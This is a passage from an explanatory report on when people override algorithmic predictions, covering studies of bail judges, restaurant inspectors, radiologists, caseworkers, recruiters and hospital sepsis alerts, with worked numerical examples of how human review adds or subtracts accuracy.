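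By this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the predictor (95% confidence interval about 78% to 100%), and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though that figure is much less certain (interval about 41% to 97%).

The judges' overrides look more like prediction errors than the result of different goals, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants miss court dates. The results hardly changed when the researchers counted only new arrests or only violent ones, or when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society. The results were also similar for defendants of different races and ages.

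The better judges overrode the predictor about as often as the other judges and used its inputs in nearly the same way. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from those inputs. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how judges used private information.

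Some of that information had little to do with risk. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, and they also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change noticeably. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

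The better judges may also have set more effective conditions of release. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to require supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, while the others relied more on cash bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. Other judges could then copy those conditions without being as good at prediction.

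### Inspectors and admissions officers with several goals

A predictor usually estimates one outcome, but the person using it may have to consider several. For example, an inspector may make better use of the day by skipping the dirtiest restaurant if it is an hour's drive away. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) tested whether goals such as reducing travel time could justify overrides in the inspections department of a large US city.

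In early 2016, the inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. The department then added the top picks of two predictors and shuffled the lists together. One predictor was the average number of past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, 29% of those that only the average had picked, and 27% of those that only the model had picked.

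The city gives each violation one, two or five points depending on how serious it is. Restaurants that only the inspectors had picked averaged 6.8 points. The predictors' picks averaged about five points more, equivalent to one additional serious violation per visit. The simple average did about as well as the model, although the sample was too small to rule out a considerable difference.

Inspectors skipped about 148 restaurants that only one of the predictors had picked. If those were as bad as the ones they visited, inspecting them instead of 148 of the inspectors' own picks would have uncovered about 740 more points. But no one knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors hadn't limited their visits to the top of the predictors' lists. This can't show whether inspectors used private information, because an inspector who knew that a restaurant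 had a new and careful owner would have skipped it regardless of its rank.

Other goals don't explain the overrides well. Inspectors most often said that the lists didn't account for distance, yet they often drove past a closer restaurant that a predictor had picked. They also didn't clearly favor restaurants with overdue inspections, more serious violations or more customers. The published version of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* concludes that inspectors overrode the lists partly to consider other objectives, but that this did not improve outcomes.

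The inspectors may have trusted rules of thumb that the data didn't support. For example, they thought that older businesses had more violations, and the restaurants they picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the predictors' picks. Still, inspectors can have useful information that a predictor based only on past violations lacks. A manager in another city pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more inspections around the start of the season, when they get busy and may fall behind on hygiene.

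University admissions officers have so many goals that it may be impossible to say whether an override was right. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, officers saw a score from one of two models that estimated how likely the university was to admit an applicant, based on its past decisions. The scores were meant to help officers decide which applications to read first, at a time when fewer applicants were submitting test scores. A more favorable score barely raised an applicant's chance of admission. An officer who has read the essays and recommendation letters has little reason to change a decision because of a forecast of what the office usually decides. Officers weren't told when the other model disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a display of uncertainty.

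### Radiologists who combine evidence badly

People can also override a good prediction because they combine it incorrectly with their own evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI predictions for some cases and, for others, contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the AI predictions did not.

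Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Moehring about the experiment, in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI on its own was more accurate than about three quarters of them, so most would have done better by copying it. The radiologists moved their assessments toward the AI's predictions but gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

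An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors work. Write a probability p as odds, p / (1 − p). A radiologist can then combine a personal estimate with a prediction as follows:

combined odds = own odds × (prediction odds / base-rate odds)^w.

The fraction in parentheses measures how strongly the prediction points toward or away from disease compared with the base rate. The exponent w is the weight the prediction should get. It is 1 if the prediction is based entirely on new evidence, and 0 if it only repeats what the radiologist has already considered.

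Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease and that the radiologist, having noticed a shadow on the X-ray, puts the risk at 40%. In one case, the AI's estimate is 30% and reflects the same shadow. In another, it is 1% and reflects details that the radiologist didn't use. The radiologist treats both predictions as new evidence, but gives them only half the weight that new evidence deserves, so w is always 0.5:

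| | AI repeats the radiologist's evidence | AI adds new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own estimate | 40% | 40% |
| AI's estimate | 30% | 1% |
| Correct combined estimate | 40% (w = 0) | 6% (w = 1) |
| Radiologist's combined estimate | 57% (w = 0.5) | 17% (w = 0.5) |

When the AI's 30% prediction rests on evidence the radiologist has already seen, the radiologist treats it as a second sign of disease because it is above the 10% base rate. The radiologist therefore counts the shadow twice and ends up further from the right answer than without the AI. When the AI adds new evidence, the radiologist adjusts their estimate in the right direction but not far enough. If a follow-up test is worth doing only when the risk is above 10%, a radiologist whose estimate stops at 17% will order it, overriding an accurate prediction that should have ruled it out.

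Radiologists in the experiment showed a similar pattern. According to Moehring, they became more accurate when the AI was confident, especially when it was confident that a patient did not have the disease, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The gains and losses roughly canceled out. Agarwal and colleagues concluded in their 2023 working paper that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better for either the radiologist or the AI to handle a case alone.

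Other professionals may make different errors. In an experiment that Moehring describes, fact-checkers used an AI system's estimates of whether statements were true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. The radiologists judged the quality of their own information fairly accurately but underestimated the AI. Telling radiologists how accurate the AI is might help them, but fact-checkers would also need to learn how often they are wrong.

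### Swiss caseworkers and a weak forecast

Ignoring a prediction is an updating error only if the prediction contains useful information. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. Caseworkers at public employment offices first estimated how long each new job seeker would be unemployed. They then saw an algorithm's forecast for a randomly chosen half of 3,183 job seekers. About three months later, they gave new estimates for some of the job seekers. They had changed their estimates only slightly more for job seekers whose forecasts they had seen than for the others.

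The forecasts were poor, so this was not necessarily stubbornness. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. When the algorithm's forecast was 100 days longer, actual unemployment was only about 4 days longer on average, compared with 33 days for the caseworkers' estimates. The forecasts had looked much better during development, but the developers had collected data for only five months and had to estimate the length of many spells of unemployment that hadn't ended.

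Arni and Körtner point out that about 60% of the forecasts would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. Caseworkers underestimated the length of unemployment by 82 days on average, so almost any forecast that was usually longer than theirs would move the estimate in the right direction more than half the time. Even random numbers can do this, because they tend to lie above estimates that are too low and below estimates that are too high. The caseworkers could have learned to be more pessimistic in general, but they had little reason to adjust their views of individual job seekers.

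### Looking skilled and avoiding blame

People may also override a prediction they believe. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker whose employer can't observe skill directly but sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's own forecast and the outcome. High-skill workers predict better than the algorithm and low-skill workers predict worse, so ideally only high-skill workers would override it. But then the employer would take every override as proof of high skill, and low-skill workers would start overriding too, to look skilled.

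Suppose that half of workers are high-skill and right 90% of the time, the other half are right 60% of the time, and the algorithm is right 70% of the time. Low-skill workers could be right 70% of the time by always following the algorithm. In Weitzner's model, solved with these numbers, they instead override it in about 78% of the cases where they disagree with it, and are right only about 62% of the time. A correct override makes the employer 66% confident that the worker is high-skill, compared with 57% if the worker follows a correct prediction. A wrong override lowers the employer's confidence to 24%. At an override rate of 78%, overriding the algorithm and following it are, on average, equally good for the worker's reputation.

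Weitzner assumes that workers know how skilled they are and care only about their reputation. A worker who also cared about being right would override less. In the model, low-skill workers override more when the algorithm is less accurate, partly because skilled workers then disagree with it more often, which makes an override look more like a sign of skill.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) directly tested the effect of reputation. He hired 450 freelancers on the online labor platform Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

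When switching to the AI's answer was visible rather than private, workers did it less often (26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%) and were less accurate (76.4% instead of 79.1%). They gave about 0.6 fewer correct answers for each switch they held back, so most of these overrides were mistakes. Everyone used the same AI and knew that the evaluator was supposed to consider only their expected accuracy. Neither private information nor distrust of the AI can explain the difference between the groups.

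The workers seem to have worried that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. When they could choose a quality for their public feedback to mention, more than twice as many chose confidence in their judgment if the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI than if it would not. Their worry was reasonable, because when Almog had returning workers evaluate each other, they penalized three additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they earned more by picking accurate colleagues.

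Concern about reputation can also lead people to follow predictions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. A judge who releases someone without a recommendation may take all the blame for a later crime, whereas a lenient recommendation shifts some of that blame away from the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterward. Misconduct hardly changed, so overriding fewer recommendations did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

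Fear of blame may also explain an odd result from the Swiss experiment. The employment service wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment, but caseworkers who saw the forecasts held more early follow-up meetings with job seekers who were predicted to be unemployed only briefly. Arni and Körtner suggest that a favorable forecast gives supervisors a benchmark. If someone with a good forecast is still unemployed months later, the caseworker can no longer say the case was difficult.

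One piece of evidence for this explanation is that caseworkers who saw no forecast did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, so they don't seem to have already preferred easy cases. But the experiment varied only whether caseworkers saw a forecast, not whether supervisors could use it to judge them. The extra meetings helped job seekers with short forecasts, who left unemployment sooner and earned no less afterward. The experiment can't show whether the same meetings would have helped people with long forecasts more.

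### Rules and limited overrides

Some overrides have little to do with what the person thinks of the prediction. At the Pennsylvania child-protection hotline, for example, the law required workers to investigate certain cases regardless of their risk score. Other rules make overrides harder, for instance by requiring a supervisor's approval. Whether such rules help depends on how good the overrides are.

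*Better Together?* reports a child-protection trial in which teams of about five social workers discussed each reported family and decided whether to investigate. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They were free to ignore it. Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, even though teams investigated the same share of families with or without it.

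The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. One likely reason is that the score measures how much danger a child is in, while the value of an investigation depends on how much it would reduce that danger. A family with a long record may score high but already be getting all the help the agency can offer, while a family that has just taken in a violent relative may score low. The teams' notes suggest that seeing the score led them to talk more about family structure and recent changes, which the score did not capture. The score may have saved them the work of piecing together a family's history.

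The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. The researchers estimated limits on how well the algorithm could have done, and concluded that teams who saw its score probably made better decisions than it would have made alone. This finding gives little support to a rule requiring teams to investigate every high-scoring child. It is less certain than the effect on injuries, which was estimated directly from the randomized comparison. The trial also tested only decisions made by teams, so one worker deciding alone might not do as well.

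Sometimes limited resources restrict how many overrides people can make. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can override a default rule only a certain number of times, perhaps because there are few places in better housing. The caseworker should override only if the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for a later case. Suppose two cases and one override remain, and an override would gain nothing in half of all cases and 10 on average in the rest. Saving the override for the last case would then gain 5 on average, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of at least 5. If a few cases offer very large gains, the caseworker should wait longer for one of them.

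A caseworker may follow a recommendation despite knowing that it is wrong. In data on homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers deviated from the usual assignments more often when people had recently moved out and freed up places. They also deviated more on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing could also explain this. The researchers had no written rule to compare the decisions with, so they inferred one from past assignments. Some apparent overrides may therefore be cases the inferred rule got wrong.

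### Dislike of algorithms

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still better than the human alternative. People can also override accurate predictions because they have private information, make errors when updating their beliefs, or worry about their reputation. Weitzner's workers, for example, "avoid" the algorithm without disliking it.

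To isolate the effect of disliking algorithms, a researcher can give people identical advice and vary only whether they think it comes from an algorithm or a person. The restaurant study used a different method but came close to ruling out dislike of algorithms. The department told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants to their lists, but didn't say that an algorithm had picked them. The inspectors reportedly liked the idea of using data, yet they skipped most of the added restaurants. They may have preferred their own judgment to anyone else's, in which case they would have rejected a colleague's list too.

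The radiologists are a less clear case. They moved toward the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight, which could reflect either dislike of the AI or ignorance of how accurate it was. If they gave the predictions the right weight after learning the AI's accuracy, ignorance would be the better explanation. Dislike of algorithms is also not universal. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

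### Telling useful overrides from costly ones

Many decisions prevent people from observing the outcome they would need to judge them. A court can see whether a released defendant commits misconduct, but not what a detained one would have done. A health department finds violations only where it inspects, and a workshop never learns whether a truck it repaired would have broken down without the repair.

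Overrides can be evaluated only on the cases where the person's decision differs from the one based on the predictor. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 128 of them commit misconduct. Following the predictor would also have meant releasing 800, including 700 of the same people. If 105 of those 700 commit misconduct, the other 100 whom the judge released account for the remaining 23. Following the predictor would have replaced those 100 with 100 defendants whom the judge detained. The judge's overrides reduced misconduct if more than 23 of those 100 detained defendants would have committed it, and increased it if fewer would have.

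Researchers can't observe whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. When Angelova and colleagues assumed that either none or all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the predictor could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Random assignment of cases to judges narrows this range because some detained defendants resemble others who got a more lenient judge. The method needs some judges who release almost everyone below a given risk score. Without them, the estimate depends heavily on how the researcher extrapolates from stricter judges.

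Random checks are simpler where they are ethical. The restaurant department could have inspected a random sample of the restaurants its inspectors skipped and compared the violations there with those at the restaurants they chose. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, but an agency may be able to use records that cover everyone. The child-protection researchers used hospital records, which include injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. But an investigation may have prevented an injury, so a child's good health afterward doesn't prove the investigation was unnecessary.

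For truck alerts, the workshop can compare the breakdown rate after ignored alerts with the break-even risk, if it knows what each repair would have cost at the time. Repairs without an alert are harder to judge, but technicians could at least write down what they heard or saw before starting one. The workshop could then compare the note with any fault the repair revealed.

It takes far more data to judge one person's overrides than those of a whole organization. Each judge in the bail study had about 610 cases and released around 500 defendants. At a misconduct rate of 16%, one judge's rate could be off by about 3 percentage points either way by chance, which is more than the average harm of 2.4 points from overriding. Past performance is still informative. Judges who did one point worse than the predictor in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half, after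 the researchers adjusted for chance. A court could use such records to learn what its better judges do differently, but it would often be wrong if it used them to decide which judges may override.

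## Whether a more accurate predictor gets more use

People tend to follow a predictor more often when they know it is more accurate. The truck technicians responded more strongly to high-severity alerts than to the less accurate medium-severity ones. In laboratory experiments, the average response rate rises with the precision of the alerts. But users often can't tell that a predictor has improved. When they can, they may put less effort into their own judgment, so their decisions may improve less than the predictions, or get worse.

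### Why users may not notice an improvement

At the rates in the truck study, a technician with 45 trucks gets about 60 high-severity alerts a year and, after about 38 of them, leaves the truck unrepaired that week. The technician would need to see what happens in about 75 such cases, which takes two years, to have an 80% chance of telling whether the risk of a breakdown is 22% or 11%. The technician also sees about 40 breakdowns a year, 31 of them without a high-severity alert. The tool may therefore seem nearly useless, even if a truck left unrepaired after an alert has a 22% risk of breaking down, about 13 times the average.

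Successful repairs also prevent the failures that would have confirmed the alerts, so alerts look less accurate when technicians are better at choosing which ones to act on. Suppose that 20 of 100 alerted trucks have a 70% risk of breaking down and the other 80 have a 10% risk. Without repairs, about 22 trucks would break down. If a technician identifies the 20 high-risk trucks and repairs them all successfully, only about 8 of the others break down. The alerts then seem to be right 8% of the time, or 10% if the repaired trucks are excluded, instead of 22%.

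This matters less when acting on an alert reveals whether it was right. A farmer who checks a cow for mastitis sees at once whether the milk has clots. A mechanic may find a worn part, but that doesn't prove the truck would have broken down that week.

In other jobs, people see whether a prediction was right only if they follow it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a model of this situation by De Véricourt and Gurkan, in which people may never find out whether a machine is better than they are. With truck alerts, by contrast, the technician learns whether a truck would have broken down only by leaving it alone.

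Even when users know that a predictor has improved, they may have no reason to act differently. The AUC measures how well a predictor ranks all cases, but a decision depends only on whether the risk is above the break-even risk. Take a workshop with 1,000 machines, of which 38 will fail, and a break-even risk of 10%:

| Predictor | Estimated risks | AUC | Machines worth repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
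| Old | 100 machines at 20%, 900 at 2% | 0.72 | 100 |
| New, version A | 100 at 20%, 300 at 5%, 600 at 0.5% | 0.83 | The same 100 |
| New, version B | 100 at 20%, 100 at 12%, 800 at 0.75% | 0.84 | The same 100 and 100 more |

Version A ranks machines much better than the old predictor does, but only among those that aren't worth repairing anyway, so mechanics who carry on as before are making no mistake. Version B has almost the same AUC as version A, but it justifies 100 more repairs, which could prevent up to 12 failures. Version A would be useful in a workshop with a break-even risk of 4%, where the 300 machines at 5% would be worth repairing.

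### A model in which better AI reduces effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who decides whether to hire a candidate. An AI system gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The recruiter can rely on the score or make an effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. The effort reduces the recruiter's gain by C, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision.

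A good candidate's score has the probability density a × s^(a−1), and a bad candidate's has the density a × (1 − s)^(a−1). The number a measures how accurate the AI is, and at a = 1 the score carries no information. If a share p of candidates are good, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | s) = p × s^(a−1) / [p × s^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter makes the effort only if this probability is between C and 1 − C, because otherwise the risk of a mistake is too small to justify it. A more accurate AI pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates. With half of the candidates good and C = 0.2, the model gives these results:

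| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates checked | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 81% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 84% |
| 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 91% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 98% |

As the AI improves, joint accuracy first falls and then rises. The last column rises throughout, so the recruiter is always better off with a better AI, and checking less is not a mistake. The employer may still lose out, for example if it bears the cost of bad hires and pays the recruiter by the hour.

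Whether a more accurate AI improves joint accuracy depends on the cost of effort, C. If the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, joint accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.4% when C is 0.1 but rises from 91.0% to 92.9% when C is 0.3. In the model, effort always leads to the right answer, so distrusting the AI never makes decisions less accurate. This is unrealistic for people who are less accurate than the AI even when they try, like the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

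### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at math to interview for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so he knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters by the hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

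He randomly gave them no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right. He told them how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. The main results cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
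| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters followed the more accurate AI more often, but they did not make more correct decisions with it. The one-point difference in favor of the 75% AI could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favor of the 85% AI to 4 points against it. Recruiters with the 75% AI also scored 0.2 points higher on the scale that counts their confidence as well, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the control variables). The experiment is better evidence that recruiters did not benefit from most of the AI's extra accuracy than that the extra accuracy did harm.

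The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who spent about as long as recruiters without AI and opened about as many sections of each application. The difference therefore doesn't show that the better AI made recruiters careless.

In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Collins points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have affected how carefully they worked. Only eight practice cases came with AI recommendations, and about seven of these would be right with the better AI and six with the worse one, so recruiters can't have learned much about the difference from practice.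 Collins expects the effects on time and effort to hold up in a repeat of the experiment, but not the effect on accuracy.

The 53% figure is also strangely low. Someone who ignored the 75%-accurate AI and was right 72% of the time would still agree with it in about 61% of cases, if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Combined with the share of correct decisions, the 53% figure implies that recruiters rejected about 95% of this AI's wrong recommendations. Its mistakes may have been easy to spot, which could explain why recruiters did as well with it as with the better AI, even if they were no more attentive.

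Experienced recruiters were right slightly more often with the 75%-accurate AI than with the 85%-accurate one (76.3% versus 74.2%), while other recruiters did slightly better with the 85%-accurate AI (72.4% versus 70.3%). With the near-perfect AI, experienced recruiters did worse than the others. Dell'Acqua concludes that experts are more likely to go against an AI, which helps only if it makes mistakes they can correct. These subgroups are small, so the differences are uncertain.

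### When people expect too much of a better AI

Dell’Acqua's recruiter knows exactly how accurate the AI is. Qi and Wang study what happens if people misjudge it. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time between projects. Each project takes a setup time t0, after which the AI attempts it and fails with probability q. The worker then spends a time t on review, which misses a mistake with probability e^(−t). The number of successful projects per unit of time is

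(1 − q × e^(−t)) / (t0 + t).

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker knows the AI's quality, q, a better AI always leads to more successes, because the worker can safely review less and take on more projects. A worker who underestimates the AI also benefits from improvements, but less.

Overestimating the AI can reverse the benefit. In the following example, the worker has 100 units of time and t0 is 1. An overconfident worker believes that the AI's failure rate is the cube of the true one, so a true rate of 90% seems like 73%:

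| AI's true success rate | What the overconfident worker believes | Successes with accurate beliefs | Successes with overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 0% | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 27% | 33 | 32 |
| 21% | 50% | 36 | 21 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50 | 50 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 21%, the overconfident worker stops reviewing its output, and successes fall from 32 to 21, well below what the worker could achieve without AI. At a true success rate of 50%, skipping the review is the right choice in this example, so overconfidence no longer does harm.

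The reversal depends on the worker's confidence in the AI rising faster than its accuracy. If the AI improved and the worker's beliefs stayed the same, the worker would review as much as before and more projects would succeed. A company could cause the problem by overselling a new version of its software. Qi and Wang did not test their model on real workers.

They also cite a 2026 paper by Yang, Li, Roet-Green and Xu on when better AI hurts service systems in which staff verify its output or take over from it. *Queue & AI* (2026), another theoretical paper, shows that AI can clear the backlog in an overloaded service only if reviewing its output and correcting missed errors take less time, on average, than doing the work by hand. Suppose a case takes 10 minutes by hand or 4 minutes to review, and a missed error takes an hour to fix. AI then saves time only if fewer than 10% of cases contain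 a missed error. If staff respond to a better AI by cutting the review to one minute, they save time only if the share of cases with missed errors rises by less than 5 percentage points.

### When human review stops adding value

Whether review helps depends on how well people can tell a predictor's mistakes from its correct predictions. Let m be the predictor's accuracy, g the share of its mistakes that reviewers correct, and h the share of its correct predictions that they wrongly override. For yes-or-no decisions,

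joint accuracy = m × (1 − h) + (1 − m) × g.

This is higher than m only if

g / h > m / (1 − m).

When a predictor is right 85% of the time, overrides improve accuracy only if reviewers are more than about 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a correct one. That ratio has to exceed 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. Dell'Acqua's figures imply that recruiters using an AI with 85% accuracy overrode about 52% of its mistakes and 22% of its correct recommendations, a ratio of 2.4. Their overrides lowered accuracy from 85% to 74%, so, as Collins notes, they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. At the same ratio, their overrides would have improved accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about 71% of the time.

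A more accurate predictor can raise joint accuracy even when human review makes decisions worse. If the AI had been right 90% of the time instead of 85%, and recruiters had overridden the same shares of its correct and wrong recommendations, joint accuracy would have risen from 74.4% to 75.7%. Recruiters would have had to catch only 38% of the AI's mistakes, down from 52%, to cancel that gain. Less attentive recruiters would probably also override fewer correct recommendations, offsetting some of the loss. About 70% of the overrides of the 85% AI were wrong, so recruiters would have made better decisions by accepting every recommendation.

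The formula weights all mistakes equally. If the mistakes that reviewers catch are ten times as harmful as the ones they introduce, the required ratio is ten times lower, or 1.9 for a predictor with 95% accuracy. Review can therefore be worthwhile long after the predictor has become more accurate than the reviewer. The same is true in Qi and Wang's model, where a failed project loses only the time spent on it. With a setup time of 1, review stops being worthwhile once the AI fails less than half the time. If each failure also caused a loss nine times as large as the gain from a success, review would be worthwhile until the failure rate fell to 5%.

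An organization can have people review some cases and automate the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested different policies in the fact-checking experiment that Moehring described. The fact-checkers made less effort when the AI was confident, and they also overestimated their own information. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and to give people the uncertain ones along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

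A more accurate predictor helps reviewers more if the improvement comes from evidence they don't already use. Moehring suggested in an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that developers could train AI specifically on that evidence, even if this makes the AI less accurate than it could be.

In some field experiments, people added value. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes one in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a customer service experiment at Alibaba. When an inquiry was beyond the AI's abilities, employees who took over could usually make up for it, although the chats took 19% longer than comparable ones that employees had handled from the start. They were much less successful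 once the customer was upset, and those chats took 41% longer. Neither experiment compared more and less accurate AI, so they can't show how accurate AI would have to be before people stopped being useful.

Involving a person may also make others more likely to use a prediction, even without making it more accurate. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues gave customers of a European savings bank investment advice, either directly from an AI or from a banker who used the AI and made the final decision on what to advise. The bankers did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it when a banker was involved.

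As mistakes become rarer, it gets harder to keep reviewers attentive. If one prediction in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake, so an employer who looks only at results can hardly tell that reviewer from a careful one. Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that more AI assistance can lower productivity by affecting how workers develop their skills.

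An organization can check whether its reviewers still improve on the algorithm's predictions by giving them some test cases in which the prediction is known to be wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests that compare how people perform with strong, mediocre and poor AI. In the healthcare tests, experts often struggled to recognize and recover from the AI's mistakes.

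Even if technicians could no longer improve on a tool's estimate of breakdown risk, they would still have to weigh that risk against the cost of the repair, which the truck company's tool doesn't include.

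## When a response changes the outcome: timing, capacity and effective treatment

Acting on a correct alert may still not change the outcome. The nurse may have already called the doctor, the doctor may be busy with another patient, a message between them may not get through, or the treatment may not work. Hospitals have tested the effect of alerts on outcomes more thoroughly than truck fleets or farms have, partly because several hospitals have assigned alerts at random. Their trials suggest that sepsis alerts may save some lives, though probably fewer than the most favorable studies imply. Alerts for kidney injury have changed care without reducing deaths.

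### Alerts about patients whom staff are already treating

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and the patient's chances get worse if they start late. A sepsis alert therefore helps mainly by saving time:

time gained = time of treatment without the alert − time of treatment with it.

The time a patient gains from an alert can be much shorter than the alert's lead time, which is how long it sounds before the doctor would have made the diagnosis alone. If an alert has a lead time of two hours but the doctor reads it an hour and a half after it sounds, the patient gains half an hour. If the patient is already receiving the antibiotics, the patient gains nothing, however accurate the alert is.

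The best-known example of this problem is a sepsis predictor from Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the predictor on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of stays and caught 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Of the flagged stays, 12% involved sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of those patients. Only 183 flagged stays, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

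Other hospitals had very mixed results with the same predictor. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65. Epic has since replaced the predictor with a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but precision was still low and staff got many alerts. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee a longer lead time, because a predictor that uses doctors' orders as inputs can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

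An alert that sounds before a doctor orders treatment does not always speed up the order. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* covered 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. For 22% of them, the alert sounded after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. For the other 78%, it sounded before the order but did not shorten the time to it. Emergency doctors may have been examining these patients anyway.

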